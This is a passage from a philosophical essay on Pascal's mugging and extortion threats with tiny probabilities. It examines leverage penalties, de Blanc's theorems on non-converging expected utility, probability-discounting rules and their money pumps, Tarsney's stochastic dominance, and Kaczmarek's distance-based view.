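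That conclusion holds only if credence depends on the size of the prize relative to the payment. Bob's credence depends on the number of victims alone, so each letter can be worth up to 50 cents to him whether it threatens a thousand people or a trillion. He would refuse one demand for $10 but might agree to 25 demands for 40 cents each, which also come to $10. To prevent this, he has to apply his ceiling to everything a writer has threatened so far.

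In *Pascal's Muggle*, a man with a credence of 1/N in a mugger's promise to save N people values the promise at one expected life. He declines to pay $5 for it because charities offer better value. He thinks a promise to save 1/500 as many people is 500 times as likely to be genuine, so he buys that promise for a penny and gets the same expected life.

Branwen also expects the agent to learn from its mistakes. The agent lowers its constant each time a mugger fails to deliver and eventually stops paying, which limits its total losses. This works much less well for threats. If Bob pays and no catastrophe follows, he learns almost nothing, because he would expect the same outcome whether the threat was real or empty. He can find out that it was empty only by refusing to pay.

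### The man who would not believe the sky

*Pascal's Muggle* describes a mugger who asks a man for five dollars and promises to save a googolplex lives in return. The man answers that his chance of affecting so many people is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. The man agrees that the mugger has extraordinary powers but still insists that the offer is a lie, because no evidence that could reach his brain would be strong enough to overcome so low a probability.

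A few days later, a physicist shows him simple equations that exactly fit all observations of dark energy. He works out that, if she is right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, which would give them too much influence over the future, so he concludes that her equations must be wrong.

Branwen finds a similar problem with climate change, which may affect trillions of people if humanity survives for thousands of years. A strict 1/N rule seems to require us to start with a credence below one in a trillion that we can do anything about it.

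Yudkowsky answers this version of the objection by supposing, very roughly, that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life and that its future depends on the 100 billion people who have lived so far. The leverage penalty then gives a person a prior of about 10^-68 of being one of them. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, as much as the results of 226 coin tosses, and looking around a room can provide it. The same reply works for the trillions of people whom climate change may affect, but not for a googolplex of people.

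Even with a googolplex lives at stake, a man who applies the penalty can still take account of what he sees in the sky. Suppose N lives are at stake, he starts with a credence of 1/N, and he sees something a billion times likelier if the mugger is telling the truth. His credence rises to about a billion divided by N. That is still minuscule, but paying now saves about a billion lives in expectation, so he hands over the five dollars while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying.

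By the same arithmetic, Bob is quite easy to persuade. His ceiling is worth 50 cents, so evidence more than 20 times as likely if the threat is real than if it is not could bring it above $10. The stranger would still have to provide such evidence, and anything a bluffer could equally well produce has a likelihood ratio close to 1. For a given strength of evidence, Bob's ceiling is the same whether the stranger threatens a village or a galaxy.

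Yudkowsky finds it odd to pay for something one is practically certain is false, but thinks that if he saw strong evidence for something he had assigned a probability of 10^-100, he would suspect that his prior had been a mistake. A well-calibrated reasoner should almost never see such evidence, so seeing it is a sign of poor calibration. He would start again and listen to the mugger's views on estimating probabilities.

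The mugger in the dialogue replies that if seeing the sky open would persuade you, you must already think it at least slightly possible that he is telling the truth. A consistent agent's current credence can't be lower than the chance it gives to seeing the evidence multiplied by the credence it would have after seeing it. If Bob gives the sky one chance in a billion of opening, and would think the threat 50% likely to be real if it did, his credence today must be at least one in two billion. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, that would be enough to make him pay at once.

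Yudkowsky refuses to pay and admits that he is being inconsistent. He defends this by comparing it to mathematics, where people don't know everything that follows from their axioms and may change how likely they think a theorem is after seeing a helpful step in the proof. Similarly, real evidence could show him that he had miscalculated his prior, but imagining that evidence couldn't. This is a believable account of how people think, but it doesn't settle when an agent should discard its prior, which he concedes is underspecified.

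### Are the beliefs fitted to the decision?

Kosonen's more basic objection to choosing convenient credences is that credences should respond only to epistemic reasons, meaning reasons that bear on what is true. Some people escape the paradoxes of the St Petersburg game by giving zero probability to anyone ever offering it, which Kosonen calls ad hoc. The same objection would apply to Bob if he lowered his credence in a threat because he wanted to keep his $10.

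Philosophers often argue that beliefs are irrational if they would lead somebody to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The loss is a symptom of the person valuing the same bets in two different ways. Kosonen considers the possible defence that exposure to exploitation by unlikely but enormous prizes is also a symptom of inconsistent beliefs, but finds it hard to see why it would be. Giving a strange threat one chance in a trillion involves no obvious contradiction.

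Bob might also say that every prior rests on an assumption that nobody learned from evidence. Even Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, is hard to justify from experience without assuming it first. But Bob could defend almost any prior this way, including one that happened to favour whatever he wanted to do.

Hanson's argument does better because it would apply even if nobody had asked Bob for money. Suppose Ana overhears the stranger's threat but can't pay, so she isn't deciding anyone's fate. Her credence in the threat should still be about as low as Bob's, because if only one person in a billion can decide the fate of a billion people, people standing next to such a person must be nearly as rare.

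Yudkowsky calls Hanson's argument for a leverage penalty by far the best he has heard. He also acknowledges that he wants the penalty partly because expected utility sums may not converge without it.

### De Blanc's theorem

Suppose Bob considers an endless list of dangers. The first has a probability of 1/2 and would kill 3 people, and each later danger is half as probable as the one before it and would kill three times as many. The expected deaths are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and their total is infinite. If the totals for paying and refusing are both infinite, Bob can't subtract one from the other to see which is better.

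De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a large class of agents face this kind of problem. The agent in his proof sends an input to an unknown environment and receives an output. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that the environment might follow and that fits what the agent has seen.
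- A computer program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of those probabilities. The limits may be extremely small.
- The agent's utility has no bound, and its size is always at least as large as some computable function that also has no bound.

If a computable utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of any input that this kind of agent hasn't already tried is undefined. A bounded function always gives a finite expected utility, so a computable utility function works for this kind of agent if and only if it is bounded.

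The proof uses a function, B(*n*), that grows too fast for any computer program to calculate. B(*n*) is the largest output from the first *n* programs in a list of all possible programs, when each is given the same input and those that never finish are left out. B exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many values of *n*. The prior's probabilities for long programs cannot fall below the computable lower limits, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility, positive or negative, at least as large in size as one divided by their probability. Each of these hypotheses adds a term of size at least 1 to the expected-utility sum, so the sum does not converge.

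De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and compare whole policies. If harms have no limit that a program could detect, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or minus infinity. If benefits have no such limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc considers this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, and compares it to caring about your perception of your family instead of about your family.

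Bob would have this problem even if nobody had threatened him. The stranger's letter draws his attention to one term in the sum, and throwing the letter away leaves all the others. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function. He also suggests giving some computable environments zero credence, as Ana does with the flood. An uncomputable utility function could work too. The theorem doesn't cover utility functions that depend on more than perceptions, but their sums might still fail to converge.

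A leverage penalty is another way to avoid the conclusion. It can lower a hypothesis's probability below any limit that a program could calculate, which violates the second assumption. In Bob's list of dangers, dividing each probability by the number of deaths would reduce the expected deaths from successive dangers to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1.

The leverage penalty works there because the original probabilities were already shrinking. Yudkowsky points out that a 1/N rule isn't enough by itself. A 1/N chance of saving N people, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1, and so on would each add one expected life, so the total would again be infinite. He therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, but described the overall problem as wide open.

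Finite sums still don't guarantee a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, and allows it many kinds of utility function. In one example, AIXI should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. To rule out such cases, the paper requires the utility function to be continuous.

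### When paying might cause the same harm

Bob might still reply that the dangers cancel out, because paying is just as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. The stranger could be testing whether people give in to threats and might kill everyone if Bob pays.

The two probabilities have to match very closely. If a billion lives are at stake, a difference of one in 10^15 between them is worth $10 to Bob. If each probability is about one in a million, they must agree to within one part in a billion, and nobody can estimate a stranger's behaviour that precisely.

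The threat itself also disturbs the balance. Suppose Bob gives a probability of one in a million to the story that the stranger will kill a billion people if Bob refuses, and the same probability to the story that the stranger will kill them if Bob pays. He then receives a letter saying that they will die if he refuses. If the letter is just 1% likelier in the first story, that story becomes more probable than the second by about one in 100 million, and paying is worth about $100 million to Bob. Yudkowsky makes the same objection in *Pascal's Muggle*, arguing that even if the two stories started out exactly balanced, the mugger's words wouldn't be exactly as likely in both.

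Sometimes the probability of disaster is the same whether or not Bob pays. If an asteroid is on its way and a fraud claims to control it, paying him has no effect on whether it hits. But for Bob to assign equal probabilities, he must be *certain* that the man is a fraud. If he leaves any chance that the man controls the asteroid and would keep his word, paying makes an impact less likely, unless some opposite effect happens to cancel this out.

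The probabilities are also equal if Bob's evidence is perfectly symmetrical. For example, a stranger might show him two identical envelopes and say that opening one will kill a billion people, without saying which. Bob has no reason to prefer either. An ordinary threat breaks this symmetry, because the threatener wants something and has to say which choice will bring the harm. A second, equally credible stranger could restore the symmetry by threatening the same harm if Bob pays, at least until one of them offers slightly better evidence.

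Bob may not know which probability is larger, but the two are equal only if his evidence favours neither story. If he has good reasons to think that paying is more dangerous than refusing, he should refuse because of that greater danger, not because the dangers cancel.

Partial cancellation is more useful to someone whose credence already falls in proportion to the number of victims. Bob's ceiling means he would pay at most 50 cents in response to any letter. If he also thinks paying is 99% as likely as refusing to cause the deaths, he would pay at most half a cent, however many people the stranger threatens.

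## Dropping outcomes below a probability threshold

Ben, the neighbour below the dam who leaves the flood out of his deliberations, is using what philosophers call probability discounting. Someone who discounts chooses a threshold, treats any probability below it as zero when making decisions, and maximises expected utility with the remaining probabilities. Discounting doesn't change Ben's beliefs, so unlike Ana, he can still respond to new evidence.

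### From Bernoulli to Monton

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed the original St Petersburg game, also suggested the first version of this rule, writing that very improbable cases should be "neglected and counted for nulls". In dollars, the game pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A player who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 counts only the first 13 tosses and values the game at about $13.

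Kosonen lists the thresholds that later writers chose. The French naturalist Buffon picked 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet picked 1 in 144,768. That was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody would worry about it. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, went much lower, to about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row.

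Smith (2014) argued only that we may discount small probabilities, but Monton argues that we ought to. According to Kosonen, Smith also allows that the threshold might not apply to choices with finitely many possible outcomes. If it doesn't, Smith's view is of little use to Bob, because his letter involves only a few possible outcomes.

Monton's main reason is that we only live once. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates this with a choice between a certain gain of 990 and a gamble that wins 1 million with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01. Somebody who could take it millions of times should do so, because the wins would make up for the losses, but somebody who can take it only once will almost certainly lose 10. Likewise, if Bob pays one stranger $10 to prevent a one-in-a-billion catastrophe,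 he will almost certainly get nothing for it.

### One threat under three rules

Ben still has to decide which small probabilities to ignore. Kosonen examines several versions of discounting, including these three:

- Naive discounting drops every *outcome* whose probability is below the threshold, and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
- State discounting drops every *state* whose probability is below the threshold. A state is a way the world could be that settles what each choice would lead to.
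- Tail discounting ranks the outcomes of each choice from worst to best, trims a slice of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and rescales the rest.

Suppose Ben uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to burn down Ben's house, which is worth $400,000. Ben thinks there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that the stranger will do it if he refuses, and no chance if he pays. Paying $10 spares him an expected loss of $20, so without a threshold he should pay. If the stranger is the only danger to the house, all three versions let Ben refuse. If he faces other dangers too, the three versions give different results.

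| Ben's situation | Naive discounting | State discounting | Tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger is the only danger | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| There is also a 1 in 5,000 chance that the house will burn down by accident | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| The risk of an accident is the same, but the stranger threatens Ben's $300,000 boat instead | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

In the second row, Ben's chance of losing his house is 1 in 4,000 if he refuses and 1 in 5,000 if he pays. Both figures are above the threshold, so a naive discounter counts the difference in full. A state discounter treats "the stranger burns the house only if I refuse" as a separate state with a probability of 1 in 20,000 and drops it.

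In the third row, losing the boat is a separate outcome, and it is improbable enough for a naive discounter to ignore. A tail discounter ignores the worst 1 in 10,000, which consists entirely of house fires, so the loss of the boat still counts and avoiding it is worth $15.

Tail discounting therefore gives little protection against threats to someone who is already in danger of something at least as bad. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. She points out that a tail discounter probably wouldn't ignore human extinction, even if it were very unlikely, as long as both better and worse outcomes were likely enough. If a stranger threatens to wipe out humanity, a tail discounter who already thinks extinction is fairly likely must consider the threat, even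 if refusing raises the probability of extinction by only one in a quadrillion.

Kosonen describes a version that compares each outcome with what would happen if the agent did nothing. For Ben, doing nothing means refusing, so paying gives him a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving his property and otherwise loses him $10. He ignores that chance and refuses in all three rows. But this version must sometimes violate stochastic dominance, the principle behind the argument about deaths on a distant planet.

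In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that most real choices are like those in which Ben faces other dangers. A voter's candidate is rarely certain to lose without her vote. The candidate might have a 50% chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly. Tarsney thinks people describe such choices as involving "very small probabilities" because they focus on the difference they make, when they should care about how things turn out. On his view, a tail discounter has no good reason to ignore a threat that makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, while a state discounter makes the mistake of focusing on the difference her choice makes.

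### Splitting risks up and adding them together

With a probability threshold, whether someone ignores a danger can depend on how they describe it. Suppose Bob ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 15,000, and he thinks a stranger might destroy his house by fire or by flooding, with a probability of 1 in 20,000 for each. He ignores both if he treats them as separate outcomes, but if he treats them as the single outcome of losing his house, its probability is 1 in 10,000 and he has to consider it.

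Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. But a fire might spare Bob's garden shed, while a flood would wash it away. The outcomes would then differ slightly in value and count as different again, so he could go back to ignoring both. In the interview, she gives the example of human extinction from a pandemic between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. Each hour's risk might be below the threshold even if the total risk was high. Every extra second before extinction could also add a little value to the world, so a later extinction would count as a different outcome.

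Naive discounting sometimes drops every outcome as too improbable. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to, say, 99,998. Each of the 100,000 prizes is equally likely, so each has a probability far below Buffon's threshold. The ticket is obviously valuable, but naive discounting gives no sensible value for it.

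Pruss proposes trimming half the threshold from each end and replacing the trimmed values with the nearest value that remains. With Buffon's threshold, the five highest prizes all become $99,993 and the five lowest become $4. The ticket keeps its expected value of $49,998.50. This also solves the problem of the fire and the flood, because Bob now adds up the probability of everything at least as bad as a given loss, so it no longer matters how finely he divides those outcomes.

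Independent risks can also add up across many decisions. Suppose a city receives 10,000 bomb threats over several years, and the mayor thinks each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. The probability that at least one is real is:

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%**

If the mayor's threshold is 1 in 5,000 and she considers the threats one at a time, she will ignore every one of them.

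Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against all thresholds of this kind in *Against the de minimis principle*. ("De minimis" is the legal term for something too small to matter.) They claim that either ordinary people with limited time and information won't be able to use a threshold, or it may lead people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the certain death of a person. If a lottery will kill one of a million people, for instance, each faces only a one-in-a-million risk, although somebody is sure to die.

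Isaacs (2016) objected that discounting goes wrong over a series of choices. Smith and Monton both replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Pruss similarly proposes applying the trimming to policies instead of single decisions. If the mayor compares a policy of investigating bomb threats with a policy of ignoring them, she will see the 63% and investigate.

This reply works well for the mayor, but it is harder to apply when different people make the choices. Rethink Priorities describes an example of Chappell's in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each launch a missile, at moderate cost, with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone launches, the chance of success is again about 63%. But if everyone has a threshold of one in 100 million and considers only their own missile, nobody launches. To avoid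 this, each person must take the others' choices into account. Kosonen objects that what you ought to do would then depend on whether distant strangers, whom you can't influence, face the same choice.

Accumulated risk is much less of a problem for someone who ignores Pascal's muggers. If Bob's threshold is one in a million and he gives each mugger a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, he would have to meet about a billion of them for the total to reach his threshold. The muggers' claims also aren't independent. If nobody has powers from outside the Matrix, every mugger who claims to have them is lying, so meeting more muggers hardly raises the chance that one is honest. The case for adding risks together is stronger for ordinary criminals, who act separately and have the means to carry out their threats.

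### Dominated choices and preferences that go in circles

A naive discounter ignores any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. If a flood is that improbable, the discounter is indifferent to a free flood barrier, just like someone who gives floods zero credence. The usual fix is to use small probabilities to break ties between otherwise equal options.

Kosonen shows that using small probabilities to break ties isn't enough. In her example, the threshold is 3%, and Ben can choose between two gambles. The first gives him a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. The second is the same except that in one case, with a probability of 1%, it pays $100 instead of $10, so it can't turn out worse. This gives him a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. But Ben drops the $100 prize from both gambles and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. The first gamble is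 then worth about $5.05 and the second only $5, so there is no tie to break, and he picks the first even though it is worse.

Tie-breaking also seems to make it harder to justify ignoring tiny probabilities in other choices. Rethink Priorities imagines someone who is offered one of two missile launchers for free. One has a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping an asteroid, and the other has half that chance. She should obviously take the better launcher. But if she can tell the probabilities apart and cares about the difference, it is hard to see why she should ignore them when deciding whether to buy a launcher.

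A state discounter avoids the mistake with the two gambles but may have circular preferences. Kosonen gives an example with gains, and a similar one works for extortion. Suppose Bob drops states with a probability below 2%. An extortionist will draw a number from 1 to 100 and destroy $1,000 of Bob's property if it is 1 or 2. Bob can pay $10 to cancel the draw, or $1 to make the extortionist ignore the number 2.

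| Number drawn | Bob's loss if he refuses | His loss if he pays $10 | His loss if he pays $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,001 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When Bob compares refusing with paying $10, the numbers 1 and 2 make up a single state with a probability of 2%. He counts it, expects to lose $20 by refusing, and prefers to pay $10. When he compares paying $10 with paying $1, paying $10 is better only for the number 1. He drops that state and prefers to pay $1. When he compares paying $1 with refusing, the numbers 1 and 2 lead to different pairs of losses, so they are separate states and he drops both. He then prefers to refuse, so his preferences form a cycle.

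Bob could avoid the circle by using the same division of states for all three options. He would then drop the numbers 1 and 2 and refuse. But if the extortionist withdrew the $1 offer, Bob would pay $10. It seems absurd that his decision to give in should depend on an offer he rejects.

This difficulty is an instance of Cibinel's general dilemma for discounting. Some gambles, like Pruss's lottery, consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so a discounter needs a procedure for choosing which improbable outcomes to drop. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either leads to conclusions as fanatical as those of ordinary expected utility theory or produces cyclic preferences. Tail discounting leads to the fanatical conclusions because it counts tiny changes in the probability of a catastrophe that is already fairly likely, while state discounting produces cyclic preferences.

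Tarsney proves a related result that doesn't depend on any particular procedure. Anyone who ignores all sufficiently small shifts in probability, even for outcomes that are already fairly likely and however much is at stake, must accept circular preferences, violate a very weak form of dominance, or deny that every outcome could be better or worse than it is. The third option resembles the cap on harm, and it is hard to believe because a stranger can always threaten something worse.

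### Paying to prevent a rescue

Tail discounting avoids both the dominance problem and the circles, but Kosonen shows that it is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for something they could have had for free. The version below changes her setting and some of the amounts.

Ben's threshold is 2%, and he doesn't trim small losses from the outcomes he keeps. Kosonen calls this stochastic discounting, and the closely related tail discounting has the same problem. A stranger offers Ben a free gamble. Ben has a 98% chance of receiving $1,000 outright. Otherwise, the stranger will toss a coin and either give Ben $1,000 or destroy $1 million of his property. But before the toss, the stranger will offer to call it off and let Ben leave with nothing.

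At the start, the loss has a probability of only 1%, so Ben ignores it and values his 99% chance of $1,000 at $990. But he knows that if he reached the coin toss, he would face a 50% chance of losing $1 million and would gladly accept the stranger's offer to call it off. That leaves him with a 98% chance of $1,000 overall, which he values at only $980. So he pays the stranger $5 in advance to withdraw the offer, though he could have had the same gamble for free by turning the offer down when it came.

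Ben could avoid paying by deciding in advance to refuse the offer and then sticking to that plan. Kosonen finds this unacceptable because Ben would have to choose an even chance of losing $1 million over leaving unharmed. The problem would remain if the loss were $1 trillion.

He could also follow a rule against paying for any plan that he could carry out for free. He would then keep his $5 and call off the toss if he reached that point. By his initial estimate, he would be giving up $10 of expected value, but nobody would have exploited him. Kosonen considers such rules but concludes that no plausible policy protects discounting from the money pump.

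The money pump doesn't favour fanaticism, though, because the fanatic who paid $50 to prevent a trade was no better off than Ben. It seems worse that Ben ignores a danger while it is mixed with other possibilities, but would give up a great deal to avoid it once it is separated from them. This looks like a mistake even if he loses no money.

### What gets past the threshold

Discounting doesn't stop small probabilities of enormous harm from controlling people's decisions when those probabilities are slightly above the threshold. Suppose Ben's threshold is 10^-6 and his credence that paying would prevent some harm is 2 × 10^-6. With naive or state discounting, he counts the harm in full, so if paying costs him 10, he should pay whenever the harm exceeds 5 million. A tail discounter who faces no other danger ignores half of that probability and pays only if the harm exceeds 10 million, but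 a threatener can easily threaten twice as much harm.

The next table gives the smallest harm that would justify paying $10 when the probability is exactly at the threshold and the agent counts it in full.

| Threshold | Harm above which the agent pays $10 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | $100,000 |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | about $1.4 million |
| 1 in a million | $10 million |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | $20 quadrillion |

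Monton's threshold may be low enough to satisfy people who dislike ignoring real dangers, but at that threshold Bob, who values the lives of everyone on Earth at $80 quadrillion, should pay up to $40 to a stranger who threatens to kill them all. Buffon's threshold would protect him from that stranger, but he would also ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing his house, which many people would pay to insure against. As Kosonen notes, following Beckstead and Thomas, every threshold seems either to allow some objectionable choices or to rule out some acceptable ones.

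A sharp threshold also makes people care far too much about tiny changes in probability that cross it. Suppose Ben's threshold is one in a million and a stranger threatens $1 trillion of damage. Ben would pay nothing to avert the threat at a credence of 0.99 in a million, but up to $1.01 million at a credence of 1.01 in a million. A threatener just below the threshold could therefore gain up to $1.01 million by producing evidence that is only about 2% more likely if the threat is real than if it isn't. Ben would also have reason to pay almost that much for a tiny reduction in risk that took his credence back below the threshold.

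Defenders of discounting can make the threshold vague or, as Monton suggests, reduce the probabilities just above it without reducing them to zero. Ben would then pay less for a threat whose probability is just above the threshold, which makes his behaviour less erratic. Kosonen replies that a larger harm could make up for the reduced probability. A threatener could therefore compensate by naming a larger figure.

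### Where could a threshold come from?

Buffon took his threshold from what reasonable people ignore in practice, but they ignore such a risk only over a short period. If a man has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day, his chance of dying within a year is about 3.6%. He may sensibly not worry about dying today and still buy life insurance. Condorcet's figure has the same weakness, since it also depends on choosing a day instead of an hour or a decade.

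Monton thinks that each person may choose their own threshold, within reason. This fits his argument about living only once, because people differ in how much risk they will accept in their own lives. Kosonen finds it less suitable for ethics, where the question is which option is better, not which one someone prefers. If two mayors with the same evidence and concern for their citizens respond differently to a bomb threat, saying that they chose different thresholds does little to justify the difference.

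Another possible source of a threshold is the chance that one's own reasoning has failed. Perhaps Bob should not use a probability of one in a quadrillion if he makes a mistake in one calculation out of every thousand. But allowing for error usually raises the probability. Suppose Bob has an argument that the threat has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being real, but he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is badly wrong. If it is, he would give the threat a credence of 1 in 1,000. His overall credence should then be at least one in a billion, which is a million times what his argument suggested. Doubts about his own reasoning therefore give him a reason to distrust extremely small probabilities, but not to replace them with zero.

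Rethink Priorities defends the more promising idea that the threshold depends on how precise the evidence is. The essay distinguishes known chances from credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. The chance that a fair coin will land tails 100 times in a row is tiny, but anyone can calculate it exactly. Bob can't calculate the chance that a stranger who claims magical powers really has them. He can't tell from his evidence whether his credence should be one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, so he may be allowed to ignore the possibility when he decides what to do.

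This account would explain why people should fire the missiles at the asteroid but needn't pay the mugger. It also makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it puts the threshold where people's evidence no longer lets them tell one probability from another. The principles of rational choice are the same on both sides of the threshold, but below it people lack the information to apply them.

The argument is weakest where it treats a probability too small to measure as zero. If Bob can't tell whether the probability is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, he could just as well use the higher figure, and with enough lives at stake he would then pay. Imprecision seems to support a permission to refuse better than a duty to refuse. The threshold would also depend on the agent's evidence. A bank that has recorded thousands of threats can estimate much smaller probabilities than Bob can,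 so it would have to take seriously some threats that he may ignore.

### A line that moves with the background

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that rationality requires us only to reject options that are stochastically dominated. This rule has no fixed probability threshold. Under it, if Bob considers the stranger's letter by itself, he may either pay or refuse, because neither option dominates the other. Paying makes the worst outcome less likely, but refusing gives him a better chance of the best outcome, in which no harm comes and he keeps his $10.

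That seems far too permissive, since it would also let Bob refuse to spend $10 to remove a 10% chance of losing his house. Tarsney answers that Bob's choice never determines everything he cares about. If Bob cares about the total amount of good in the world, he is also uncertain how much good there is apart from his choice. When this background uncertainty is large enough, an option with a higher expected value can come to dominate one with a lower expected value.

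Let *c* be the cost of paying, *H* the size of the harm, and *p* the probability that refusing will bring it about. Assume that paying removes the danger and that the background is independent of Bob's choice. Paying is at least as good by stochastic dominance if the following holds for every level *x*:

**P(background between *x* and *x* + *c*) ≤ *p* × P(background between *x* and *x* + *H*)**

The left side is how much paying adds to the probability that the total ends up at or below *x*, because the payment could lower the total that far. The right side is how much refusing adds to the same probability. If the left side is never greater than the right for any *x*, the total is never more likely to end up at or below *x* if the agent pays than if the agent refuses.

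The right side can't be greater than *p*, however large a harm the threatener names. So if the background has more than a *p* chance of falling within some range of width *c*, Bob may refuse.

Suppose Bob measures all value in dollars, and his uncertainty about the background follows a curve that falls off exponentially on both sides of a central peak. On average, the true value is $10 billion away from the peak. These illustrative figures show when Tarsney's principle would require Bob to pay $10.

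| Reduction in probability if Bob pays | Harm above which expected value favours paying | Harm above which dominance requires paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $1 billion | about $1.05 billion |
| 1 in 500 million | $5 billion | about $6.9 billion |
| 1 in 2 billion | $20 billion | No harm is large enough |

The two principles nearly agree about the most probable threat, but Bob may always refuse the least probable one. The threshold below which he may always refuse is about one in a billion. It follows from dividing the $10 cost by the $10 billion spread, so nobody had to set it by convention. There is no sudden jump at the threshold, because the harm needed to make paying compulsory rises steeply as the probability falls toward it.

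The protection gets weaker as Bob becomes more uncertain. If the spread were $10 quadrillion, the line would fall to one in a quadrillion, and someone unsure how much value there is in distant galaxies might have a far greater spread. A smaller demand also lowers the line. With the original spread, demanding $1 instead of $10 lowers it to one in 10 billion, so splitting a demand into smaller ones can work here too.

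Tarsney admits that it looks implausible at first for uncertainty about distant galaxies to affect whether Bob has to pay a stranger, but he defends this implication. Bob can't easily avoid this by going back to a fixed threshold, because Wilkinson's opponents of fanaticism had a similar problem with ancient Egypt. The principle applies most clearly to people who care about the total value in the world. Someone who cares only about his own house has less background uncertainty, and Tarsney's principle would leave him free to refuse many threats that most people think he should take seriously.

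Whenever Tarsney's principle lets Bob refuse to pay, it also lets him pay. Tarsney thinks this matches what most people believe about such gambles, that taking the long shot is rational but not required. In his later paper, he recommends a similar middle position to people who dislike fanaticism. They can have incomplete preferences, so that they prefer neither paying nor refusing but don't regard the two as equally good. Bob could then keep his $10 without having to claim that everyone who pays is making a mistake.

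## Ignoring the far-fetched instead of the improbable

Someone who uses a probability threshold treats a magic spell and a freak snowfall alike if they are equally unlikely and equally important. In the unpublished draft *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, Kaczmarek thinks this is a mistake. In his first case, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In his second, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for your pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days.

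Kaczmarek would back away from the man but play the warlord's game, even though he stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He suspects many people would do the same. A few people he spoke to thought it rational to turn down both offers, but even they found it especially odd that anyone should *have* to pay the man.

As he describes them, the cases don't quite rule out a probability threshold. If the offers to save a quadrillion lives and a few million have the same expected value, the spell must be far less likely to work than the snow is to fall, so a threshold between the two probabilities would separate the offers. But suppose the man promises to save the same children as the warlord, and you think his spell is exactly as likely to work as the snow is to fall. Then no threshold can separate the offers, yet the man still seems much easier to ignore.

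### Distance from one's model of the world

Kaczmarek's explanation uses possible worlds, which are ways the world could have been. A possible world is close if it differs only slightly from the actual one. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has pointed out that improbable events can happen in close worlds. For example, a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, but such a run only requires the coin to land the way coins normally do.

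Nobody knows exactly which world is actual, so Kaczmarek measures distance from a person's model of the world, which is their best understanding of its laws, history and present state. An outcome is far away if it would force them to change that model a lot. Snow in Los Angeles would require very little change, unlike a working magic spell, which would overturn the model.

The biggest changes concern the laws of nature. If invisible goblins pulled objects to the ground instead of gravity, rockets would still need fuel and bees would still pollinate flowers, but we would be badly wrong about how the world works. An outcome can also be far-fetched without breaking any laws of nature. A man who discovered that he was a brain in a vat might have been wrong about nearly everything in his own life even if he was right about physics.

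Kaczmarek first considers the principle that people may ignore any outcome that is far enough away. He rejects it because people are often unsure which model is right. Suppose you are evenly divided between string theory and loop quantum gravity. Switching on a device in your garage will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if loop quantum gravity is true. Kaczmarek gives the disaster a distance of 1 on string theory and 100 on loop quantum gravity, so its average distance is 50.5. With a cutoff of 50, the principle would let you switch the device on and ignore an even chance of destroying the world.

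A higher cutoff doesn't solve the problem. In his next example, exactly one of three events will happen, and you divide your credence among three models.

| Event | Distance on model 1 (credence 49%) | Distance on model 2 (credence 49%) | Distance on model 3 (credence 2%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
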